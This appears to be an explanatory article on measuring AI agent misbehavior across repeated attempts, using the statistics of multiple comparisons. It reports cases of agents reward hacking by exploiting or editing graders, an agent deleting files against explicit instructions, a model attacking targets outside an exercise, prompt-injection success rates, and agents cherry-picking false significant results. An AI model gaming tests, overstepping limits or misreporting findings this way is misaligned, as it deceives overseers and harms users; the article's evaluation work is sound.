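# Repeated Sampling and Misbehavior in AI Agents as a Multiple Comparisons Problem

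## Agents, attempts and statistical tests

In statistics, the multiple comparisons problem is that a researcher who runs many statistical tests is likely to get at least one false finding, even if each test alone seldom errs. Running an AI agent many times increases risk in a similar way. On each run, the agent may cheat on the tests that score its work or break a rule. Even if the chance of this is small on each run, at least one failure becomes likely over enough runs. Statisticians have methods for limiting false findings across many tests, and people who evaluate or deploy agents could use them if the two problems are similar enough.

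### Agents and attempts

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (roughly a word or part of one). A language model agent is such a model placed in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, software runs it and appends the output to the text, and the model uses the updated text to write its next command. The loop ends when the model submits a final result or the software stops it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents, a familiar kind, as systems that navigate a repository (the folder holding a project's code), modify the code, run shell commands and execute tests.

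An attempt is one complete run of an agent on a task, from the instruction to the final result. In *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), agents worked in simulated organizations with no person approving each step. The median run contained 22 tool calls, or 41 when the software kept prompting the agent to finish. The attempt is still the natural unit to count, because the person who delegated the work usually sees only the final result.

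Two attempts at the same task can differ because the software usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, called sampling, instead of always taking the most likely one. When an agent is fixing a bug, a different word early on can lead it to open a different file first, reach a different diagnosis and write a different fix. The environment can also change between runs, for example when a web page is updated, a server responds slowly, or a colleague edits a file.

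Misbehavior varies from run to run. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces an experiment in which a model cheated in 80% of runs under one fixed prompt. Misbehavior was less frequent when the UK government's AI Security Institute gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. It therefore makes sense to define a per-attempt rate *p*, the probability that an agent misbehaves in a single attempt, but *p* is specific to a model, task and wording, and can change a lot when any of them changes.

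Evaluators run many attempts because a single attempt gives little information about a rate. Lee and colleagues needed 13,968 runs to compare 12 models. Developers also have an agent produce several solutions to the same problem so that they can keep the one with the best score. After a product is released, each use is another attempt, even though users don't think of it as sampling. Do and colleagues put the number of coding agent users in the millions, and at that scale even very rare behavior turns up. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used it to replay 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged 34 of them, about one in 1,600, for behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

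### Reward hacking and rule breaking

The label "misbehavior" covers two kinds of conduct in an attempt. The first is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task as intended. The grader, which scores the attempt, can be a test suite, a program, or another model.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. On one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of the hidden test suite. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model could complete half the time. The model cheated often enough that the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts. It was about 11.3 hours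 if they counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR regarded neither number as a robust measurement.

The other kind of misbehavior is breaking a rule that someone gave the agent, which can happen without a grader. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in just over 100 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to copy certain files, repair and test the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. The first ten of eleven such jobs went without trouble. On the eleventh, the agent was clearing out a test area in which 614 folders were pointers to the live files. It followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 files that it should not have touched.

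That counts as misbehavior here, even though it looks like an accident, because the rule was explicit and the files were gone. The rate of such events matters to someone deciding how often to run an agent, whether or not anything like intent lies behind them. NIST, the US standards agency, takes a similar view of cheating in evaluations. It holds that a solution spoils a measurement if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if it breaks no written rule and regardless of what the model understood.

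### The grader and the judge

The judge is the person, program or model that decides which attempts misbehaved. The judge should be separate from the grader, since a reward hack is by definition an attempt to get an undeserved score.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) presents a benchmark that separates the grader from the checks for cheating. Each agent works in a folder with a programming problem, a blank solution file, a list of test cases and a script that grades the solution on those cases. The agent can read or edit the script, or copy the expected answers into its solution. To detect cheating, a language model reads the finished solution, a program checks whether the agent edited the test files, and a set of hidden test cases catches solutions that work only on the visible ones. A human reviews whatever these methods flag.

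An attempt can be a reward hack even if its solution is correct or it fails the tests. In one run, Google's Gemini altered the test script even though its solution was correct and would have passed the original script. Gabor and colleagues counted that as a reward hack. Claude Code wrote the answers to some test cases directly into its code and in some of those runs still failed the visible tests. An evaluator who looked for hacks only among the passing attempts would have missed those failed runs.

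Judges also make mistakes, and a published misbehavior rate includes their errors because it measures how often a judge applied a label. In EvilGenie, GPT-5 did well as a judge on the problems with clear specifications, with one false alarm and, as far as human review could establish, no misses. In METR's earlier *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), an automated monitor and a check of suspiciously high scores both found the same two reward hacks, but the monitor found two that the score check missed, and the score check found one that the monitor missed. Lee and colleagues avoid some of these errors by judging only with code. Each of their rules protects a specific item, such as a payment still missing an approval, and a run counts as a violation if the item changed. Few rules are so easy to check.

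### Hypothesis tests and false positives

A hypothesis test assesses whether the data justify rejecting a claim, called the null hypothesis. In a drug trial, the null hypothesis is usually that the drug has no effect. For an agent, it might be that a certain behavior occurs in at most 1% of attempts.

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 independent attempts and the judge labels four of them as misbehavior. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the highest the null hypothesis allows, four or more attempts would be labeled misbehavior in about 1.8% of such experiments. This figure is the p-value, which Patra and Jha (2026) define in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* as the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the analysis, were true. Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05,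 so this evaluator would reject it and conclude that the behavior occurs in more than 1% of attempts.

If the judge had found three cases instead of four, the p-value would have been about 7.9% and the evaluator could not have rejected the null hypothesis. That would have meant only that 100 attempts did not provide enough evidence against the claim that the rate is 1% or lower, not that the claim was true. A p-value of 1.8% also does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1.8% chance of being true. Patra and Jha warn against both misreadings, which remain very common.

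A false positive is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. If the researcher fixed the plan in advance, a test with a 5% threshold, or "level", will reject a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

The promise covers one test. Patra and Jha use the example of a school district that tries out a reading app and then measures 20 outcomes, among them spelling and vocabulary. Suppose the app does nothing whatever, so that all 20 null hypotheses are true, and suppose that the tests are independent and that each has exactly a 5% chance of a false positive. Each test then has a 95% chance of coming out correctly, and the chance that all 20 do is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one false positive is the remainder:

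$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

So the district would more likely than not find an improvement to announce, even though the app improves nothing. The problem comes from running 20 tests and then focusing on whichever one came out positive, even though no individual test was faulty.

Statisticians have procedures for controlling two main error rates in this situation. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false rejection in a set of tests; for the district, it is 64%. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected fraction of rejections that are false. A researcher who reports 100 findings and expects about five to be wrong may accept that 5% FDR, even though the FWER in the same study could be close to 100%.

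### Twenty tests, twenty attempts

The same calculation applies when the tests are replaced with an agent's attempts at a task. If the agent misbehaves on 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that 20 attempts are all clean is 0.95^20, so the chance of at least one misbehavior is again 64%.

| | Many tests | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The unit | A test of a true null hypothesis | A complete run of an agent on a task |
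| What can go wrong | A false positive | A misbehavior |
| Chance per unit | 5%, the level of the test | 5%, the per-attempt rate |
| Chance of at least one in 20 | 64% | 64% |
| Name of that chance | Family-wise error rate | Any-of-N rate, with N = 20 |

The 5% is a round number chosen to make the columns match, but it is plausible. When the software pressed agents to finish, Lee and colleagues found that their 12 models broke the rule in an average of 8.5% of runs if the user stated it in the instruction, and 43.6% if it appeared in an internal document. The agents could not complete these tasks without breaking the rule, so rates in ordinary work should be lower. Rates for individual models ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% when the rule was in a document. Independence is a stronger assumption than the 5%, because one model's attempts at the same task can easily fail together.

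Some evaluators already score a batch of attempts as one unit. In OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), an automated attacker can make up to *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. One failure is enough to fail the test, just as one false rejection in a set of tests counts toward the FWER.

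The matching numbers do not settle whether running an agent many times is the same problem as running many tests or only shares a formula with it. They also do not show whether the remedies statisticians devised for tests still work when the goal is to keep deleted folders or rigged scores rare, rather than mistaken conclusions.

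## The chance that at least one attempt misbehaves

### The formula for independent attempts

The calculation for 20 attempts at 5% works for any per-attempt rate *p* and any number of attempts *N*, as long as the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one tells nothing about the outcome of another. All *N* are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the any-of-N rate is:

$$P(\text{at least one of } N) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

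| Per-attempt rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | more than 99.9% |

The chance of at least one misbehavior rises with *N* only because the agent has more attempts in which to misbehave. The chance on each attempt stays the same, so an agent with a 5% rate still has a 5% chance of misbehaving on its twentieth attempt after 19 clean ones.

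A simpler expression works when *p* is small. Multiplying out the formula gives *Np* minus a correction of about (*Np*)²/2, plus smaller terms, so the any-of-N rate is roughly *Np* when *Np* is well below 1. At a rate of 0.1% and 100 attempts, for example, *Np* is 10% and the exact answer is 9.5%. For larger values of *Np*, 1 − e^(−*Np*) is a better approximation. It depends only on the product of *N* and *p*, so 1,000 attempts at 0.1% and 100 attempts at 1% both give about 63%. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, its monitor flagged about one in 1,600. At that rate, 100 such tasks would have a 6% chance of including at least one flagged attempt, and 1,600 tasks would have a 63% chance.

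*Np* is also the expected number of misbehaviors, even if the attempts depend on one another, because averages add up regardless. With a 5% rate and 20 independent attempts, the expected number is one, but there is a 36% chance of no misbehavior, a 38% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. The expected count is the better guide when each misbehavior adds the same loss, as when an agent deletes files, and the any-of-N rate is better when a single misbehavior, such as leaking a password, does all the damage.

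### At least one success, at least one failure

Evaluators already use this formula to measure ability. They call the result pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts solves a task. It suits coding problems where a developer can generate several solutions and pick a correct one. The any-of-N rate has the same form, with misbehavior in place of success.

The natural score for safety is the probability that all *k* attempts are safe, or (1 − *p*)^*k*. If an agent misbehaves on 10% of attempts and gets five attempts at a task, all five are safe 59% of the time. A safety test that copied pass@k directly would require only that at least one attempt be safe, which happens 99.999% of the time, so almost any agent would pass.

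*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two scores on office work. The benchmark has nine simulated workplaces, each with several hundred or more emails, documents and other records, and 110 harmless requests that an agent could carry out in a harmful way. In one task, a manager wants to meet an employee about a formal improvement plan, and the agent has to book the meeting without revealing its purpose on a calendar that the whole company can read. Four agents attempted each task five times, and an attempt counted as safe if the agent finished the job without harm or stopped to ask.

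GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts in 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 in 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 9.1%. When only one of the five attempts had to be safe, Gemini's score rose to 46.4% and DeepSeek's to 51.8%, which put DeepSeek ahead.

These safety rates are probably too low to represent office work in general, because Li and colleagues kept only tasks on which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed. In 61 of the tasks, a workplace record stated the relevant limit explicitly. In the others, the agent had to infer it from several records or from ordinary tact, so some failures would not count as breaking a rule someone gave the agent. The judge, also GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 90.0% of the attempts they checked, and over five attempts a judge has five chances to wrongly report misbehavior.

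Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sampled much more deeply, though from models giving single responses instead of agents doing tasks. Broadwater used five prompts from each of 18 risk categories in AIR-BENCH, a public safety benchmark. Broadwater first collected three responses to each prompt from four models, as an ordinary benchmark might, and then collected 100 at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8 (temperature controls how random the sampling is).

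With three responses per prompt, the models' average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With more responses per prompt, every model had a smaller share of prompts on which it never failed. This decline follows from the formula, since a prompt with a 2% failure rate has a 94% chance of producing no failures in three responses but only a 13% chance in 100.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a shorter paper on the same method, concludes that shallow evaluation substantially underestimates operational risk. This is true of the chance that at least one of N attempts misbehaves, but not of the average rate per attempt. Sampling only three responses per prompt makes the estimate of that average noisier but doesn't bias it downward. A small sample does, however, fail to identify which prompts carry the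 risk.

Broadwater's counts also depend heavily on what qualifies as a failure. Across 9,000 responses each at temperature 0, Google's small open model Gemma 3N gave harmful responses 5.4% of the time, against 1.3% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. When Broadwater also counted responses that should have been refusals but were not, the rates became 19.5% and 1.7%, and Gemma's rate went from about four times GPT-OSS-20B's to about eleven times. Any such choice affects *p* and therefore every any-of-N rate an evaluator calculates from it.

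### The same average rate with a different risk

So far *p* has been a single number, but agents are much more likely to misbehave on some tasks than on others. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step data and programming tasks that they could do honestly or by a shortcut, such as reading the grader's files. All 13 models reward hacked more often on harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts available. For OpenAI's o3, the rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%.

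Suppose that on 10% of tasks an agent misbehaves half the time, and on the other 90% it never does. Its average rate is 5%, the same as that of an agent with a 5% rate on every task. An evaluator who ran each task once could not tell the two apart. With repeated attempts at one randomly chosen task, they separate quickly:

| Attempts at one task | 5% rate on every task | 50% rate on a tenth of tasks, 0% on the rest |
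|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 64% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 10.0% |

The right-hand column never passes 10% because an agent never misbehaves on a task with no risk, however many times it attempts it. Both agents are expected to misbehave once in 20 attempts on average, but in the uneven case this average comes from about ten misbehaviors on one task in ten and none on the others.

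The result also depends on how the attempts are spread over tasks. If the uneven agent makes one attempt at each of 20 randomly chosen tasks, every attempt has a 5% chance of drawing a risky task and misbehaving on it, and the any-of-N rate is back to 64%. The average rate can therefore be used in the formula when a company's agent does a different job each time, but not when a developer runs the agent 20 times on the same bug.

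Putting the average rate into the formula can only overstate the average risk of repeated attempts at one task, as long as the attempts at each task are independent. The reason is the shape of the curve. For a fixed *N* above 1, the any-of-N rate rises steeply with *p* at first and then flattens out, so tasks with a high rate add less than tasks with a low rate take away. In symbols, if p̄ is the average rate over tasks,

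$$\text{average of } \left[1-(1-p)^N\right] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^N$$

with equality, for more than one attempt, only if every task has the same rate.

Without assuming that attempts are independent, we can only bound the chance that at least one of *N* misbehaves. It is at least *p*, the chance that a given attempt misbehaves, and at most *Np*, the sum of the separate chances. For 20 attempts at 5% each, it could be as low as 5%, if either all the attempts misbehave or none do, or as high as 100%, if exactly one in every set of 20 misbehaves. If the attempts are independent, it is 64%.

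Results from BARC-Bench help show where real attempts fall in this range. Gemini was safe on all five attempts in 23.6% of tasks. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of being safe, that chance would have to be about 75%, and Gemini would be unsafe on all five attempts in only about 0.1% of tasks. It was actually unsafe on all five in 53.6%. DeepSeek was unsafe on all five in 48.2% of tasks, compared with 0.8% under the same calculation. Only about 23% of Gemini's tasks had a mix of safe and unsafe attempts. For tasks like these, safety depends much more on the task than on chance variation between attempts.

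### How exponential curves add up to a power law

Real tasks usually have a range of misbehavior rates, some very close to zero, rather than dividing neatly into risky and safe ones. As a result, the any-of-N rate for the whole set of tasks behaves differently from the any-of-N rate for any single task.

On one task, the chance that every attempt has been clean falls exponentially, since each new attempt multiplies it by 1 − *p*. Two earlier studies, one of repeated attempts at mathematics problems and one of repeated jailbreak attempts, averaged over many tasks and found that the chance of no success fell much more slowly. In both, the negative logarithm of the average success rate after *N* attempts followed a power law, *aN*^(−*b*) for constants *a* and *b*. When the average success rate is close to 1, that logarithm almost equals the share of tasks on which no attempt has succeeded. Under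 a power law, that share falls by the same factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold, whereas an exponential decline needs only a fixed number of extra attempts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how the slow curve comes out of the fast ones. If *f*(*p*) describes how the per-attempt rates are distributed over tasks, the share of tasks still untouched after *N* attempts is:

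$$S(N) = \int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp$$

The simplest case is a uniform spread, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally common. The integral is then 1/(*N* + 1), so 10% of tasks have had no misbehavior after 9 attempts, and 1% have had none after 99. If every task had the average rate of 50%, only 0.2% would have had no misbehavior after 9 attempts, and practically no tasks would remain free of it after 99.

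The tasks that show no misbehavior after *N* attempts are mainly those with a misbehavior rate below about 1/*N*, because a task with a much higher rate has probably produced misbehavior by then. The shape of the curve at large *N* therefore depends on how many tasks have very small rates. When rates are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the share of tasks with a rate below 1/*N* is 1/*N*, which gives the power law.

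The general result covers other spreads. Suppose that near zero the density of rates behaves like *Cp*^(*b*−1), for some positive constants *C* and *b*. For large *N* and small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*N* is close to e^(−*Np*), and the integral becomes

$$S(N) \approx \int_0^\infty e^{-Np}\, C p^{\,b-1}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

where Γ(*b*), the gamma function, is just a fixed number once *b* is known. A smaller *b* means that more of the tasks crowd in near zero and that the decline is slower. With *b* = 0.5, it takes a hundred times as many attempts to cut the untouched share by a factor of ten. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law, the per-task rates must have this kind of crowding near zero.

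They checked both halves of the explanation on the data from the earlier studies, which covered 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. On each problem or prompt, the decline was exponential, as the formula requires. For most models, the rates were also concentrated near zero as the explanation requires. The exception was Meta's Llama 3 8B. Every prompt got through its defenses within the number of attempts allowed, so no group of very resistant prompts slowed the average decline, and its curve fell faster than any power law.

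The theorem also applies to reward hacks and broken rules, since it only concerns events that happen with some probability. Data on mathematics problems and jailbreaks cannot show whether the rates of those behaviors cluster near zero in the same way. The answer affects how to interpret a curve that seems to have leveled off. In the earlier example, where 10% of tasks were risky, the curve had truly stopped at 10%, but under a power law it would keep rising slowly. Data from a modest number of attempts may not distinguish the two cases, because a task with a 0.1% misbehavior rate has an 82% chance of showing no misbehavior in 200 attempts, which makes it look the same as a task with no risk. Forecasts for larger deployments have to account for these low-rate tasks.

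### Prompt-injection tests as a check

The best published numbers for checking the formula come from tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides a malicious instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. An agent that obeys the instruction acts against its user. Developers publish attack success rates for both one attempt and several, because attackers can keep trying.

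According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan found that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred, so the formula is close at ten but far too high at a hundred.

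Later results cast doubt on the 63% figure. Anthropic and Gray Swan corrected errors in the grading of Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, gives results from after this correction, again for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and puts Opus 4.5 at 16.5% for 100 attempts. These results cover only instructions hidden in outside material, while Anthropic had earlier published results for malicious users as well. The older figures are therefore weak evidence of how vulnerable Opus 4.5 was, and only a rough guide to how the risk grew with the number of attempts.

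More recent tests show the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the evaluators selected because they had worked against several models. A single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 3.0% from the formula. Rounding cannot explain the whole difference, because even a true single-attempt rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. The gap was wider for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a more vulnerable model, with rates of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% for 15, compared with 38% from the formula.

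In these benchmarks, an evaluator who makes 15 attempts tries 15 different attacks rather than sampling the same prompt 15 times. The single-attempt rate averages over strong and weak attacks and over easy and hard scenarios. The tests can show that this average poorly predicts the results of many attempts, but we cannot determine from them how much of the shortfall comes from differences between attacks, differences between scenarios, or attempts failing together for some other reason.

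Anthropic also published counts of the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, which makes some of the unevenness visible. In the coding and computer-use tests an automated attacker made 200 attempts per scenario, and in the browser test professional testers' attacks had 10. The following results are for models with extended thinking switched on and without additional safeguards:

| Test and model | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | Scenarios with a success | Formula, using the average rate |
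|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 (50%) | more than 99.9% |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) | 31% |
| Browser, Sonnet 5 | 10 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 (7%) | 9% |

The agent with a few risky tasks, in the second row, is close to a real case. In 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios, the attacker succeeded 15 times, a rate of 0.54%. All 15 successes were in one scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%. The attacker failed on all 200 attempts in each of the other 13, so the average doesn't match the rate in any scenario.

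In the two browser rows, attacks succeeded four times as often per attempt against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5, but they succeeded at least once in nearly the same number of scenarios, 11 and 9. Readers would miss this if an evaluator published only one of the rates. A safeguard can also appear to help by one measure and hurt by the other. When Anthropic added a detector for injected instructions to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, successes per attempt fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. With only 40 scenarios, this may well be chance.

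Every shortfall here is in the direction that uneven rates would produce, but that does not make the formula a safe upper limit in general. The attackers in the coding and computer-use tests had been refined against the same scenarios. An attacker who also learns from each failure during the test could do better on later attempts, so a rate measured on first attempts would be too low. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, note that jailbreak success depends on the number of attempts and call for evaluators to specify that number in advance. Otherwise, one laboratory may report 2% and another 20% mainly because their testers made different numbers of attempts.

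### Longer runs and agents that remember

A long task can also give an agent more chances to misbehave within a single attempt, because it has more steps at which the agent might cheat. Thaman gave models separate tasks and also chains of one to seven linked tasks, in which each result fed into the next. Reward hacking was rare in chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, and jumped to an average of 8.1% at five. It leveled off or dipped slightly at six and seven.

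An equal, independent chance at each step would produce a smoother curve. To reach 8.1% over five steps, that chance would have to be about 1.7%, which gives 3.3% for two steps and 11% for seven, with no jump and no leveling off. Thaman's explanation for the jump is that the fifth step is the first one graded on data the agent cannot see. Before that step, the agent can check its own work. From then on, it has to submit results without knowing whether they will pass. If this is right, the rate per step changed at the fifth step, which could not be predicted from the number of steps alone. However, the evidence is thin. Each model ran only five chains of each length, so 8.1% across 13 models is about five chains out of 65.

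The dependence is stronger when an agent remembers its earlier attempts. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play the word-guessing game Wordle with access to a set of files, one of which contained the answer. Software recorded whether the model opened that file, so no judge had to interpret the behavior. Each run was ten games in a row, and the model kept its full memory of the earlier games. Three models made 20 runs each. The researchers left out two others that had never opened the file in this setting.

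The models often played several games before they first opened the file. After that they almost always opened it again, and the rate of hacking after an earlier hack was far above the overall rate. Roth and colleagues interpret the repetition as a sign that the hacks were deliberate. Part of it may simply be that a model that has found the file no longer needs to search for it. Runs also differ in how prone they are to hacking, so a run with one hack would be more likely to have others even if the first had no effect on the rest. Comparing runs with and without memory of the first hack would help separate these explanations.

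Once a run contains one hack, further hacks raise the number of hacked games but don't affect the any-of-N rate. Estimating *p* from all the games together and putting it into the formula would therefore tend to overstate the chance of at least one hack in a run. Using only first games would understate it, since the models had often not yet found the file. Roth and colleagues avoided both errors by scoring each whole run as hacked or clean, which measures the any-of-N rate directly and needs no assumption about how the games depend on each other.

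## How far the comparison with multiple testing holds

The argument for treating repeated attempts as a multiple comparisons problem is that an agent gets many chances to misbehave, each with a small probability, and a single misbehavior is enough to spoil the whole batch. The conclusion is that whoever runs the agent should correct for the number of chances, as a careful researcher does after running 20 tests. Both the premises and the conclusion need adjusting to apply to agents, the conclusion more so.

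### The premises

A test can give a false positive only if its null hypothesis is true, and similarly, an agent can misbehave only on a task that offers some way to do it. But the comparison doesn't hold for tests and attempts that were never run. A researcher who runs one test can still have a multiple comparisons problem if other data would have led them to a different test. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths, and Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, stresses that it can happen without any deliberate fishing for results. An agent that acts on the world can do damage only in attempts that are actually run, so a complete log includes every attempt that needs to be counted.

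The small probabilities also have different origins. A researcher sets a test's false positive rate at 5%, and the test has that rate if its assumptions hold. Evaluators have to estimate an agent's per-attempt rate of misbehavior using a fallible judge, and that rate can change a lot when the task is reworded, as it did for GPT-6 Astra in the cybersecurity exercises.

The premise that one misbehavior makes the whole batch a failure holds for some harms, such as a leaked password, but not for harms that add up, such as wrong invoices.

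### Mistaken conclusions and real events

The largest difference is in what a correction does. A false positive is a mistake by whoever interprets the data. If the school district that tried out a useless reading app tests each of its 20 outcomes at a level of 0.25% instead of 5%, its chance of at least one false positive falls from 64% to 4.9%. The data and the pupils' reading ability stay the same, but the district now requires more evidence before announcing an improvement. The stricter level would also make it miss some real improvements, if there were any.

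A misbehavior is an event, and declaring a stricter limit does not make it less likely. Suppose that an agent misbehaves in 5% of attempts and its developer declares 0.25% to be the most they will tolerate. If the attempts are independent, the agent still has a 64% chance of misbehaving at least once in 20 attempts, and the limit does not restore any folders it deletes.

The correction gives the developer a target for the per-attempt rate. To keep the any-of-N rate at or below 5% over 20 independent attempts, the per-attempt rate has to be about 0.26% or lower. The developer then has to reach that rate by other means, such as further training, a clearer instruction or the removal of a permission. Alternatively, the developer can accept the current rate and limit *N*. The same 5% limit allows at most five attempts if the per-attempt rate is 1%, and only one if it is 5%.

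A threshold can prevent events when software scores each action an agent proposes and blocks the suspicious ones before they run. A stricter setting stops more suspicious actions but also interrupts more harmless work. This looks much like using a stricter statistical test, except that a stricter test's effect on false positives is known from its construction, while someone has to measure a blocker's effect. In Anthropic's coding test, adding a detector to Claude Mythos 5 barely changed the rate of successful attacks.

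### Drafts that nobody runs

Suppose a developer has an agent write 20 versions of a database script, reads them and runs one. A draft among the other 19 that would have wiped a table does no damage, so the developer should care about the chance that the *chosen* draft is bad. If they choose at random, this chance equals the per-attempt rate of bad drafts, however many drafts there are. If they choose by score, the discarded drafts matter indirectly, because the chosen draft had to outscore them and may have done so by hacking the score.

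Developers can also use discarded drafts to estimate how often an agent misbehaves. Three bad drafts in 20 suggest a rate of around 15% per attempt, but a developer who throws them away unread can't make that estimate.

Few coding agents strictly fit this case. An agent runs commands while it works, and a grader usually has to run a draft to score it. In the EvilGenie benchmark, some agents edited the script that would grade them. Such a draft has affected its environment before anyone decides whether to keep it.

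### Agents that act on real systems

If each of 20 attempts can send email, move money or write to shared files, misbehavior in any of them matters, even if only the best result is kept. Discarding an attempt does not recall an email it sent. The right analogue of the family-wise error rate is therefore the any-of-N rate, the probability that at least one of N attempts misbehaves. But statistical corrections for multiple testing help least in this case, because they work by withholding conclusions and the harm here comes from actions already taken.

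The developer can try to turn such attempts into drafts by letting each one work on a copy and applying only the result they choose. This removes most of the dependence on *N* if the copy is separate from the live files. In the case where Claude Code deleted a developer's files, the copy was not separate, because the test area contained pointers to the live files.

### Agents that analyze data

The comparison is exact when the attempts are statistical analyses. If an agent tries many analyses of one dataset and reports the most striking result, the risk is a false positive in the ordinary sense. The analyses it didn't report also count as comparisons, because the agent chose the reported p-value from the full set. Whether the agent also misbehaved depends on its instructions, because some users ask for the most striking result.

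Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often AI agents report a significant result when there is no real effect. They simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary trial of an employment program with 2,000 participants. The program had no effect on any outcome, including earnings, debt and distress, so any significant result was a false positive. The prompt asked for one compelling and defensible finding to motivate the team's next study, and encouraged exploration. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result on 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88% and GPT-6-Luna on 98%.

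The individual tests were sound, and only the selection among their results was at fault. On fresh data with no effect, programs that Luna had written for a similar simulation rejected the null hypothesis 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the expected 5%. By the formula for independent tests, about 15 tests at the 5% level give a 54% chance of at least one false positive, and about 76 give a 98% chance. The agents other than Luna reported running far more, a median of 312 to 378. But many tests on the same 2,000 people largely repeat one another, so the raw count overstates the number of separate chances for a false positive.

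Luna did no better on data from three published studies in which the researchers had shuffled or invented the treatment. It found a significant effect in 94% to 100% of the datasets, depending on the study. In another setting, Gunsilius and colleagues gave Sonnet 5.5 the data from a classic 1994 comparison of fast-food employment in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. This time, however, the model refused, saying that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence." It sometimes recognized the dataset, but it behaved much the same when the researchers disguised the data. The same model reported false findings on 74% of the simulated datasets, so its refusal in one setting is a poor predictor of its behavior in another.

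### Correcting for a choice by replaying it

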